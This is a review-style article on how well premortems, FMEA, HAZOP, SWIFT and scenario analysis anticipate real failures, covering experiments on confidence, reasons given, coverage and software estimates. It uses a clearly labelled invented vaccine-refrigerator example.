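# Premortems, failure-mode brainstorming and scenario analysis: how well they anticipate real failures in technical design

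## The methods and how their success can be measured

Premortems, failure mode and effects analysis, structured what-if sessions, hazard and operability studies and scenario analysis are methods for imagining how a design or plan could fail before anyone builds it or carries it out. A group who know the work meet, usually under a leader, and write down what could go wrong, or what future conditions the design might have to withstand. They then change the design to address the items that worry them. Armed forces, chemical companies, car makers, hospitals and ordinary project teams use these methods, the oldest of which dates from the 1940s. It is harder to establish whether the lists contain the failures that later happen, partly because researchers may count different things when they judge a session's success.

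Suppose a clinic keeps its vaccines in a refrigerator that has to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and the staff must decide how it should warn them when it gets too warm. They can fit a siren in the corridor or a sensor that texts the nurse on call. They prefer the text message because nobody is in the corridor at night. Before they buy the sensor, five of them spend an hour asking what will go wrong with it. They will come up with a list, but they can't tell whether it will include the things that go wrong over the next two years.

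### Premortem

In a premortem, the leader tells a team that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The American research psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise more than 30 years ago, according to McDermott (2023), who learned it from him and works at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes a session that starts with a briefing to the team on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally leave unsaid out of politeness. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and the rounds continue until the list is complete. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. McDermott's version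 takes less than half an hour. She allows two minutes for writing, asks for answers more specific than "budget" or "management", and ends with two more minutes in which people write what they themselves could do to prevent the failure.

A premortem differs from asking "any concerns?" at the end of a meeting. The team treats the failure as a fact, so members explain it instead of debating whether it could happen. Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Members also write down their explanations before anyone speaks. McDermott saw the value of writing first at a class Klein gave in 2022. He showed the audience the agenda and asked for comments, but no one spoke. When he asked who had privately questioned it, hands went up quickly, including hers.

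Not every premortem has both features. MITRE's *Premortem Canvas* (2018), a worksheet of questions, has the team imagine itself two years ahead, describe an utter failure in vivid detail and discuss the causes as a group, but it doesn't instruct members to write alone first. A result reported for "the premortem" may therefore reflect only one of the features.

A premortem covers the whole plan. Team members can blame its imagined failure on a battery, a budget or the chief executive's retirement, and the procedure doesn't steer them towards any one kind of cause.

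### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts instead with the parts of a design. The team goes through the design and lists its failure modes, the specific ways in which a part, step or system can go wrong. According to the American Society for Quality's guide *FMEA*, the US military developed the method in the 1940s. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, puts the year at 1949 and adds that Ford, sometimes credited with inventing it in 1977, was already using it before then, as was Toyota. The best-known military version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department wanted the work to begin early in design and to cover all probable failures within agreed ground rules.

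In ASQ's account, a team drawn from design, manufacturing, maintenance, customer service and so on divides the product or process into parts or steps. It states what each one is for, as a verb and a noun ("send alarm"), and brainstorms the ways in which that function could fail. For every failure mode the team writes down the consequences and the possible causes. Then come three scores, usually from 1 to 10: severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detectability. The last runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, since a high score means that people would probably not notice the failure in time. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

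risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

It can range from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes failure modes from a radiotherapy department in Erlangen, Germany. One begins when an administrator mistypes a returning patient's details, doesn't find the old record and opens a second one. The possible effect is radiation injury, presumably because whoever plans the new course of treatment would not see the earlier dose. The department scored this failure mode 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, which multiply to 320.

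| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second record for a returning patient | Radiation injury | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 |
| Treatment plan ready too late | Delay | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Ambiguous labels on treatment fields | Mix-up of plans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |

A delay ranks above a possible mix-up of treatment plans only because the department expects delays much more often. The mix-up is far more severe and just as easy to catch. Some engineers find that ranking hard to accept, even apart from the mathematical objection to multiplying ranks. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations introduced a replacement called action priority. The team looks up the three scores in a table that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least, and gets a rating of high, medium or low (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues,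 *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, 2026).

Teams mostly set FMEA scores through discussion, but occurrence and detectability can sometimes be calculated from records. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) show how in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, for cases where staff check for the same error twice and note what each check catches.

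### HAZOP and SWIFT

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a methodical search for departures from what the designers intended. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces it to 1964, when the British chemical company ICI was designing a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design, according to *Safety first* (2016), a history from the Society of Chemical Industry. ICI had reasons to persist, according to Crawley, because one of its new plants took about three years to reach full capacity and it abandoned another within six months of start-up. It tried the finished method on a boiler plant in 1968. Courses opened to outsiders in 1974, the year an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the first course was full.

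A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a design one node at a time, where a node is a length of pipe, a vessel or one step of a procedure. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) describe the routine in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*. The team states what should happen at the node, then combines a parameter such as flow, temperature or pressure with a guide word: "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "other than", "early" or "late". "No" plus "flow" is a blocked or empty pipe, and "as well as" might be an impurity in the feed. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for realistic causes, works out the consequences, notes the existing safeguards and recommends changes. Mocellin and colleagues warn that such an orderly procedure can give people a false sense of having covered everything.

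The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker than a full HAZOP, and chemical engineers developed it for cases where a full HAZOP is not appropriate. A facilitator uses prompt words to lead the team in asking "what if this step goes wrong?" The team examines a whole system or subsystem, such as a ship's propulsion, whereas a HAZOP team would examine the pipes one by one. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its guidance *SWIFT*, recommends four to eight people. The leader prepares a checklist from accident reports, standards and similar sources. The team then takes one category at a time (operating errors, maintenance, utility failures and so on), brainstorms questions, and consults the checklist only when ideas run out. It writes down all the questions before answering any, to avoid interrupting the brainstorming. The guidance is inconsistent on whether members should see the checklist beforehand.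 In one paragraph the leader circulates it, and in another it is kept from the experts.

Its worked example is the transfer of fuel between two ships. The team asks what would happen if the operator connected the hose to the wrong tank, and answers that the tank could overflow. The existing safeguard is the operator's training. The team judges this insufficient and recommends an independent check before pumping starts.

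Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, introduced SWIFT to hospital risk managers as a flexible, high-level alternative to FMEA. SWIFT can be much faster. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared it with a healthcare version of FMEA by asking matched groups of five to examine the same blood-thinning service. The SWIFT session lasted two hours and the FMEA session lasted six, including lunch.

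### Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, a group writes out several possible futures and judges how a design or plan would fare in each. Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used scenarios to think about nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made them famous in business in the early 1970s. Practice varies more than with the other methods. In a common version, the group starts with a decision and a date some years off. It lists the forces that could affect the outcome, picks those that are both important and uncertain, and combines them into two to four scenarios. It then tests the design against each one, looking for choices that hold up in most of them and for early signs of which one is coming true.

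In one story for the clinic, the mobile operator might close the network that the sensor uses. In another, the clinic might move to a basement with no signal. The participants control neither condition, and a team going through the sensor part by part could easily miss both. A scenario group, however, would be unlikely to think of the door that doesn't quite shut.

### What researchers can count

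Suppose the clinic team chose a premortem and listed ten reasons for failure: a dead sensor battery, a sensor that reads too low, a power cut, a failed compressor, a door left ajar, no mobile signal, a nurse's phone on silent, an out-of-date phone number, a nurse who ignores the message after too many false alarms, and a cleaner who unplugs the refrigerator. Over the next two years, five things go wrong: someone leaves the door ajar overnight, an alarm goes to a nurse who has left the clinic, a spam filter blocks a message, a software update resets the temperature limit, and a delivery of vaccine sits on the reception desk all afternoon because nobody knows it has arrived. The case and the results below are invented.

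| Measure | What it records | The clinic's result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | Entries on the list | 10 |
| Confidence in the plan | Members' own rating, before and after | Down from 8 to 6 out of 10 |
| Experts' ratings of quality | Entries that outside experts find plausible | 9 of 10 |
| Coverage | Share of the failures that happened that the list contained | 2 of 5 |
| Unobserved entries | Listed failure modes with no record in the period | 8 of 10 |
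| Changes to the plan | Alterations that the list prompted | 1 (a spare battery) |
| Final results | What happened to the system | 5 failures, some vaccine lost |

The list from the one-hour session missed three of the five failures, and the only change it led to dealt with a battery that never died. The session still counts as a success if judged by the length of the list, the session's effect on confidence and the experts' opinion. A team that put in less effort and listed only the door, the phone number and the spam filter would have scored poorly on length but reached 60% coverage, with no unobserved entries.

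Most experiments on the premortem count reasons, ask about confidence or collect ratings. The 30% gain that Klein quotes for prospective hindsight was a gain in the number of reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, a critical summary of what he calls a thin literature. Gandhi (2021) had participants make a prediction or set a goal, list at least two reasons and report their confidence. A fall in confidence is welcome if the plan was bad, but a team can lose confidence for reasons unrelated to what later breaks. Expert ratings come closer to measuring whether a team anticipated real failures, though an expert may find a failure plausible that never occurs, or dismiss one that does.

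Laboratory studies usually can't measure coverage, the share of actual failures that a team listed, because nobody carries out the plans they use. Measuring it requires a working system and enough time for failures to occur. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, used three years of incident reports from an English hospital trust to check two FMEAs on a pair of antibiotics. They found that 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%) were of types the teams had listed.

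Coverage depends on whether one counts reports or kinds of failure. In the Erlangen department, staff filed 133 relevant reports in 15 months, and 91 of them (68%) matched failure modes already on the list. But those 91 reports fell under only 11 failure modes, and the department derived 16 new ones from the rest, so the list included 11 of the 27 reported failure modes, about 41%. The higher figure is more useful for judging how much of the daily trouble a team foresaw, and the lower one for judging how many kinds of failure it missed.

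Matching an entry to an event also takes judgement. Potts and colleagues found this when two of them independently compared the SWIFT and FMEA lists for the blood-thinning service. The two agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they had to add a category for partial matches. Vague entries make the problem worse, since one like "communication breaks down" would match nearly anything. A longer list can never lower coverage, so a team could also raise its coverage by writing down everything it could think of.

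Entries that are never observed can reveal that kind of padding, but they are easy to misread. In Erlangen, 12 of the original 23 failure modes never appeared in a report, which doesn't make them mistakes. A fault that occurs once in ten years on average has about an 82% chance of not occurring in any given two years. Staff may also fail to report what they see, so Kornek and colleagues raised occurrence scores when there were many reports but never lowered them when reports were missing. Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir (2007), in *Heuristic evaluation*, describe the same problem in software testing. If test users never visit the part of the program where evaluators predicted a problem, the prediction is counted as a false alarm.

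Comparing predictions with real outcomes is fairer where errors are frequent. In *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, Baber and Stanton predicted the errors people would make at a ticket machine, then watched real customers, and the predictions compared well with what they saw. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber recommend scoring such methods with signal detection theory, which weighs correct predictions against false ones, instead of asking users whether they like the method. This works for a vending machine, which has a fairly short list of possible errors, but is much harder for a power station.

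The remaining measures are changes to the plan and final results. Klein's best example is of a change. At a premortem on software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had been silent through the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. *A Multi-Perspective Approach*, an article on usability testing, sets an even stricter standard, under which a method is effective only if the system it examines gets better. Potts and colleagues accept that ideal for hospitals but doubt that anyone can apply it cleanly, because it would be difficult to separate the effect of the analysis from everything else that changed.

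Acting on a list also distorts the other measures. If the clinic had fitted a door alarm and put someone in charge of the phone numbers, it would have prevented the two failures it foresaw. The three remaining failures were not on the list, so coverage would have dropped from 40% to zero and every entry would have counted as unobserved, even though the clinic would have had two fewer failures.

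## Controlled experiments on the premortem

### The 30% figure

Klein's 2007 article cites one piece of research in support of the premortem, an experiment published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They described events to people and asked them to explain the outcomes, but did not study plans or teams. According to *Moving the Frame Forward*, Nicholson's 2019 psychology thesis on group decisions, they varied certainty and time. To vary certainty, they told some people that an executive had completed a report by the deadline and others that the executive may have completed it. To vary time, they wrote either that the executive "will complete" the report or that the executive "completed" it. People who explained an outcome presented as certain gave more reasons, about 30% more by Collins's account, and those who explained an uncertain one found it harder.

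Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The experiment does not support the word "correctly". As Nicholson notes, Mitchell and her colleagues could not conclude that the explanations were any better. They seem to have had no way to check, because the executive in the scenario was imaginary and so had no true reasons for finishing the report on time.

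Suppose the clinic team had listed thirteen reasons for failure instead of ten, an increase of 30%. If the three extra reasons were a spam filter, a software update and an unattended delivery, the team would have foreseen all five of the failures that happened, instead of two. If they were a flood, a thief and a lightning strike, the team would still have foreseen only two, or 40%.

Nicholson also attributes the benefit to certainty rather than to the change of tense. If that is right, the useful part of Klein's instruction is probably that it states the plan's failure as certain, and imagining oneself in the future matters less than the name "prospective hindsight" suggests.

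### Drops in confidence

Several later experimenters tested whether a premortem makes people less confident in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students evaluated a plan for responding to H1N1 flu. Each student did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or served as a control. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

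The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative because those students also looked for faults but weren't told that the plan had already failed. A focus on what is wrong therefore can't explain the whole gap. Veinott and colleagues credit both the focus on failure and the certainty that it had happened, which fits what Mitchell's group had seen with the executive and the report.

The students then proposed solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. That group may have repaired the plan better than the others, but its confidence had also fallen furthest, so it had the most room to recover. Nobody carried out the plan, so it is unknown whether the drop in confidence or the recovery was justified.

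Ten years later Veinott, by then at Michigan Technological University, tested the premortem on a simpler plan. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem* (2020), showed 53 students an email from the university's IT department saying that, after a possible security breach, they had five days to change their password or lose network access. The students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely and wrote down why. Another imagined that it had succeeded completely and explained why, an exercise the researchers call a "promortem". A third did an unrelated task. Everyone then rated their confidence again.

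Confidence dropped more after the premortem than in the other two groups (p = 0.024). The reported effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. Only the premortem group differed from the control group. Explaining an imagined success didn't measurably raise confidence, at least for a plan as routine as changing a password. This suggests that imagining a plan's outcome shifts people's views only when the outcome is bad.

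In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do the premortem either alone or in a group. They found no significant difference in confidence (p = 0.772) or in how well the students felt they understood the plan (p = 0.124). The F value they report for confidence, 0.85, doesn't match its p value, though 0.085 would. They conclude that working in a group did no harm, but the sample is small for that conclusion. With about 21 students in each condition, an experiment would miss a difference of half a standard deviation roughly two times in three.

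Klein, who invented the premortem, helped test it in 2010, and Veinott has worked on most of the studies of confidence, so it helps that a separate team looking for the premortem's side effects also saw confidence fall. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies (with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection) and a pilot, all run online, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted NBA playoff results (937 people), predicted fantasy football results (708), set themselves a health goal (615) or tried to solve anagrams (85). Pay depended on the outcome in all but the health study.

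Gandhi's team compared the premortem with a "preparade", in which people explain an imagined success; a "preflection", in which they explain an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad; and a control group that did nothing. Each study included three of these four conditions. People who did a premortem were less confident, and the gap was clearest against the preparade. Part of that gap could come from the preparade raising confidence, so it may overstate the premortem's own effect.

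### Which reasons people give

Gandhi and colleagues also coded each reason by whether its cause was within the person's control, such as skill or effort, or outside it, such as the weather or bad luck. People who imagined failing blamed outside causes more than people in the other groups did. This is consistent with self-serving attribution, the habit of crediting yourself when things go well and blaming circumstances when they go badly.

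This could spoil a premortem in a way that counting the reasons would not reveal. If the clinic's nurses write down "the mobile network went down", "the supplier sent a faulty sensor" and "there was a heatwave", they will have a reasonable number of reasons, but none about leaving the door ajar. They will also have little they can change, except perhaps the supplier.

Still, premortem participants may have been right to blame outside causes. People who predict basketball results can't influence them, and a star player's injury is a good reason for a wrong prediction. To show that these participants were biased, and not just thinking harder about luck, Gandhi's team would need to know why the predictions and goals actually failed. Without that, the people who imagined success and credited their own skill may have been the mistaken ones. The case for bias is stronger for health goals and anagrams,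 where effort matters more.

People in these studies also explained their own failures, alone and online. In a team, other people's mistakes are outside your control, so the same habit might lead a software developer to blame the testers and the testers to blame the developer, and both faults would be listed. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that the result applies to Klein's procedure, in which colleagues who know each other's work take turns reading out their reasons.

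Another finding from the same studies may matter more. After listing their reasons, people could act to improve their results, for instance by doing some research or changing their prediction. Those who had done a premortem were less confident than the others but did no more to improve their results. The pilot is the weakest evidence for this, with only 85 people across three groups, but the other studies were large for this field.

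Researchers at Michigan Tech compared the premortem with a similar worst-case-scenario method. In one experiment, 72 people from university organisations used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan face to face, and the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method. Groups thought of more solutions than individuals.

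Familiarity with the plan might explain the discrepancy. People who wrote a plan already know many of its weak points, so either method may draw them out, whereas people new to a plan may need more prompting. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and neither was designed to test this explanation. In both, the two methods produced different categories of reasons, so the premortem seems to change which reasons people think of even when it doesn't change how many. Without a record of what later went wrong, we can't tell which method's categories were more useful.

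### Errors in the field

*Premortem light* (2016), a presentation from Michigan Tech, describes the closest thing to a test of premortems on plans that people then carried out. On a challenge course, 48 student cadets in the US Army's officer training programme worked in small teams through six unfamiliar challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its normal way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and made significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. In a fuller account, the number of cadets is 52 and the errors are counted as fouls.

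The design suits a small sample because every team worked both ways, so a better team could not bias the comparison. It does not show why the fouls fell. The cadets may have foreseen particular mistakes and avoided them, or the exercise may have made them slow down and take more care. The researchers counted fouls but did not check them against a list of predictions. The cadets also knew when they were using the new technique, and people often try harder when they know a new method is being tested on them.

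A classroom study provides some weaker support. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), an MBA project on premortems, describes a study in which Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford tried the method with 187 undergraduates in six classes. Team members became better at taking each other's perspective, early on and throughout the semester, and teams took steps to improve their results. These benefits to teamwork don't show that premortems help people find flaws in a plan.

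### Decisions with a known best answer

Nicholson could judge whether a drop in confidence was deserved by using a task with a best answer. Groups of four first-year psychology students at an English university chose a president for a new campus from three candidates, whose files Nicholson adapted from an earlier group exercise. The best candidate, Roberts, had eight points in his favour and four against, while each rival had four in favour and four against. Every member saw most of Roberts's weaknesses but only a few of his strengths, which were divided among the group. Each student could therefore reasonably prefer a worse candidate, and in the first controlled experiment 78% did.

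After a group ranked the candidates, it did a version of the premortem. Members imagined that they had hired their first choice and that the next twelve months had gone badly. They discussed why while one of them wrote down the reasons, then decided whether to keep their ranking. Control groups spent the time on a word task. This version included Klein's announcement of failure but not the silent writing, so it tests one of the premortem's two main features.

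A preliminary study of 17 groups, with no control group, shows how a premortem can help. One group was evenly split between two candidates, Roberts and Stevens. A member who favoured Roberts attacked Stevens's drinking so aggressively that he ended up isolated, and the group chose Stevens. After the premortem, he argued calmly for Roberts and persuaded the others. Across all 17 groups, however, facts in Roberts's favour that only one member knew fell from 9.2% to 4.4% of what groups said about him. Nicholson thinks this was because more than half of the groups had chosen Roberts before the premortem, so many of these facts had already come out.

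The first controlled experiment had 232 students in 58 groups, of which Nicholson analysed 55. Premortem groups then spent about 34% of their discussion time on Roberts, compared with 21% in control groups, and their members were more likely to realise that they held different information. Their confidence in their own ranking fell from 6.01 to 5.70 on a seven-point scale. These results count as a success by the measures that other experimenters use.

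The premortem had not improved the decisions. Seven of the 28 premortem groups moved Roberts up, and seven moved him down. Nicholson's percentages indicate that nine of the 28 had correctly ranked him first before the premortem. If the seven that moved him down were among those nine, as the description implies, most of the groups that had been right abandoned the correct choice. None of the control groups changed its mind. Nicholson accepts that groups may have felt obliged to change their ranking after being told that it had led to disaster.

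That result is awkward for anyone who takes a fall in confidence as a sign that a premortem has worked. The leader announces that the plan has failed whether the plan is good or bad.

In Nicholson's next experiment, members read the files but no longer ranked the candidates on their own before the discussion. Nicholson also asked some premortem groups how they could fix the problems they had imagined, for example by training the new president. The two kinds of premortem group gave similar results, so Nicholson combined them. Twelve of 35 premortem groups moved Roberts up, compared with two of 19 control groups, and this time premortem groups were not significantly more likely to move him down.

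The third experiment, with 280 students in 70 groups, is the most useful because it compares the premortem with another method. Students again ranked the candidates individually before the discussion. In some groups, one member acted as devil's advocate, criticising the group's choice and looking for mistakes in its reasoning. Nicholson told all groups that they need not change a ranking they still thought correct. Roberts moved up in seven of 22 premortem groups, five of 25 devil's advocate groups and one of 23 control groups. He moved down in two groups, both of them premortem groups.

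After subtracting the two demotions, the premortem had a net gain of five groups in 22, and the devil's advocate had five in 25. Nicholson found no significant difference between the two methods. Members of the devil's advocate groups reported more friction than members of control groups, and friction was associated with greater anxiety about speaking up. The premortem groups did not report significantly more friction than the control groups in this experiment, although there had been a hint of it in the previous one.

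The evidence that premortem groups beat control groups is a little weaker than Nicholson's statistics suggest. So few groups moved Roberts up that some of the expected counts were below five, and Nicholson used a likelihood-ratio test, which still relies on a large-sample approximation. Fisher's exact test, which does not, gives a p value of about 0.10 for the second experiment, where Nicholson reports 0.045. For the third experiment's comparison with control groups, it gives 0.022 instead of 0.012, which is above the threshold of 0.0166 that corrects for three comparisons. Neither result is secure alone, but both point the same way. Across the two experiments, 19 of 57 premortem groups moved Roberts up, compared with three of 42 control groups. The premortem probably helps a group that has started with the wrong choice.

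The premortem's effect on confidence was less consistent. Groups became less confident in the inferior candidates in all three experiments, but they became less confident in their own ranking only in the first, where the premortem did as much harm as good.

### Risks from a real torpedo

None of these experimenters tested whether the failures on a premortem list later happen. Two teams came closer by asking professionals to find risks in their own line of work.

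Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) ran an experiment with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. According to Dickinson, a premortem beat brainstorming on both the number and the quality of the fraud risks the auditors thought of. Dickinson calls this fraud detection, but the article's title, *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation of material frauds*, shows that the auditors were thinking of frauds a client might commit, not catching frauds a client had committed. Klein made a similar mistake with the 30% figure.

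Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, went further by using a case whose outcome they knew. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. The teams trained in either brainstorming (50 people) or the premortem (51). Each team received the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only ever used a contact fuse. A contact fuse goes off when the torpedo hits the ship, and a proximity fuse when it gets close. The teams had 45 minutes to list the risks and recommend changes.

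A panel of senior faculty members judged the lists without knowing which technique had produced them. They scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. Items that scored above 70 on both of their scales counted as "quality" items. Because the plan came from a real project, the panel could also mark which of the teams' risks matched the project's "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic problems that the original planners had missed.

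Premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and better changes to the plan, and they were more successful at identifying the black swans. Gallop and his colleagues attribute this to people feeling freer to raise things they would otherwise choose to ignore. Observers counted how often team members offered new ideas, built on or criticised each other's ideas, or gave a different view. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation on the study, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it did not in others.

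The matches with the black swans are valuable because they come close to measuring coverage. The quality score is more doubtful because a risk has to be creative to pass, and many real failures are mundane. The score may therefore favour the method that prompts more colourful stories. If the clinic team had written "someone leaves the door ajar", the panel would probably have found it highly plausible but not at all creative, and it would not have counted.

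The black-swan comparison tested teams on surprises rather than the everyday faults that cause most trouble, because the researchers chose a case that had gone wrong in ways its planners missed. Some participants came from the defence industry and may have remembered the torpedo's history instead of predicting its failures, although random assignment should have spread them across both techniques. The panel members knew how the torpedo had failed when they decided which predictions counted as matches. Blind rating protects against favouring one technique, but the panel could still have matched generously for both. The comparison also used only one case, and a team that can foresee how a fuse will fail may do badly with a hospital pharmacy.

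### Teams, students and posters

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Measure | Result for the premortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, 1989 | People explaining short scenarios | Certain and uncertain outcomes | Number of reasons | About 30% more when the outcome was certain |
| Trotman and colleagues | 111 auditors | Brainstorming | Number and quality of fraud risks | Better on both |
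| Veinott and colleagues | 178 students | Pros and cons, cons only, critique, control | Confidence | Fell about twice as much as with either list |
| Gallop and colleagues | 101 managers and engineers | Brainstorming | Panel's ratings, matches with a real case | More quality risks, better at finding black swans |
| *Premortem light* | 48 cadets | Teams' usual planning | Errors in field tasks | Fewer errors, no extra time |
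| Michigan Tech, own plan | 72 people | Worst-case method | Number of reasons and solutions | No significant difference |
| Michigan Tech, unfamiliar plan | 82 people | Worst-case method | Number of reasons | More reasons |
| Keysor and colleagues, first | 53 students | Imagined success, filler task | Confidence | Fell more |
| Keysor and colleagues, second | 43 students | Premortem alone or in a group | Confidence | No significant difference |
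| Gandhi and colleagues | 2,345 people online | Imagined success, open outcome, nothing | Confidence, causes blamed, action | Less confidence, more outside causes, no difference in action |
| Nicholson, first controlled | 55 groups of four | Filler task | Ranking of the best candidate | Seven groups up, seven down |
| Nicholson, second controlled | 54 groups of four | Filler task | Groups that moved the best candidate up | 12 of 35, against 2 of 19 |
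| Nicholson, third controlled | 70 groups of four | Devil's advocate, filler task | Groups that moved the best candidate up | 7 of 22, against 5 of 25 and 1 of 23 |

The head counts flatter some of these experiments. People who have just talked a problem over tend to give similar answers, so each extra member of a team adds less information than an extra person working alone. If a team has *m* members and the correlation between their answers is ρ, then *n* people are worth about

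n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 people in teams of five and a modest correlation of 0.25, that comes to 50. When the team writes one list together, the loss is greater still. Gallop's 101 professionals must have formed between nine and twelve teams for each technique, so the comparison of lists depends on about 20 lists in all. One or two unusually sharp teams could make a visible difference.

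Nicholson dealt with this by averaging the scores within each group for most comparisons. Keysor's team seem not to have done so, since the degrees of freedom in their comparison of groups with individuals match the number of students. Skipping this step tends to make differences look more significant than they are, but it probably had little effect here because they found no difference.

Apart from the auditors and the defence managers, the participants in group tests of the premortem were mostly students. A premortem is supposed to bring out what experienced people know but haven't said. First-year psychology students know little about hiring a university president beyond what was in their files, and students rating a flu plan probably know even less about epidemics. These results may therefore understate how much the method helps a team of engineers with years of unspoken doubts. They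 may also overstate it, because students risk nothing by criticising a stranger's plan, while engineers may have to criticise their boss's.

Much of the work never appeared in a journal. Gandhi's and Keysor's results come from conference posters, the cadets' from a presentation and then a master's thesis, and Nicholson's from a doctoral thesis. Leaving out this work, which readers would normally trust less, would make the evidence look more favourable. The journal articles by Mitchell, Trotman and Gallop all favour the method, while the posters and theses contain most of the awkward findings, namely the tie with the worst-case method, the outside causes, and the groups that abandoned the right candidate. The literature has stayed small. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), a conference paper on ten student-sized project teams, describes empirical studies of the premortem as few.

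The best-supported finding is that premortems lower confidence, which separate groups of researchers have seen with different plans. But given Nicholson's first controlled experiment, lower confidence is a poor guide to whether a team is getting closer to the truth. People also give more reasons in a premortem than with weaker comparison methods, but it is uncertain whether they give more than with another method that also makes them think about failure. The evidence on performance is mixed. The results for the cadets' fouls and the later candidate rankings are encouraging, but Gandhi's participants took no extra action.

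Gallop's torpedo study measured coverage, which matters most to the clinic. It is a rare case of researchers checking premortem lists against what went wrong in a real project, and the premortem did better than brainstorming. Repeating the study with a dozen past projects from different fields, including some that went well, would show whether the advantage holds generally or only for that fuse.

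## Whether risk lists and scenarios improve forecasts and project results

The torpedo teams' work ended once they had listed their risks. On a real project, they would next have had to estimate how long the fuse would take, and then build it. A few researchers have followed risk lists and scenarios through to forecasts or results, in software estimates, students' deadlines, group projects and the later history of a Dutch customs system.

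### Longer risk lists and lower estimates

According to Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (2010), software projects take on average about 30% more effort than their developers estimate. Jørgensen suspected that having developers think about what could go wrong before they estimate could make them more optimistic. In an earlier experiment, students who had to think of 12 ways to fail an exam expected to do better than students who had to think of three.

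He tested the idea on 180 professionals in four countries. In each country he randomly assigned participants to spend either a little effort or more effort on listing risks. The developers then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely they were to succeed. The Norwegian participants, who were project managers at a conference, instead judged whether the next year's conference would succeed, which meant attracting at least 200 people and satisfying at least 90% of them.

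| Participants | Mean number of risks, less effort / more effort | Median estimate in hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

People who worked harder on the risks gave lower estimates and were, if anything, more confident in them. A lower estimate is easier to overrun, so they should have been less confident.

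None of the four experiments is convincing alone. Their p values run from 0.05 to 0.3 and come from one-sided tests, which are more lenient than two-sided ones. Jørgensen relies on the agreement between the experiments. Pooling the p values with Stouffer's method gives about 0.02 for the chance of success and 0.06 for the hours, so his case is fairly good on confidence and weaker on estimates.

In the Polish experiment, the lower estimates were also less accurate. Four companies had already built essentially the same system, taking a median of about 700 hours. Both groups of developers estimated far less than that, and the group with the longer risk lists was further off. Yet one of the risks the developers most often ranked first, connecting the new system to the organisation's existing databases, turned out to be a major reason why the real projects overran. Their lists covered the risks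 fairly well, but they didn't adequately account for those risks in their estimates.

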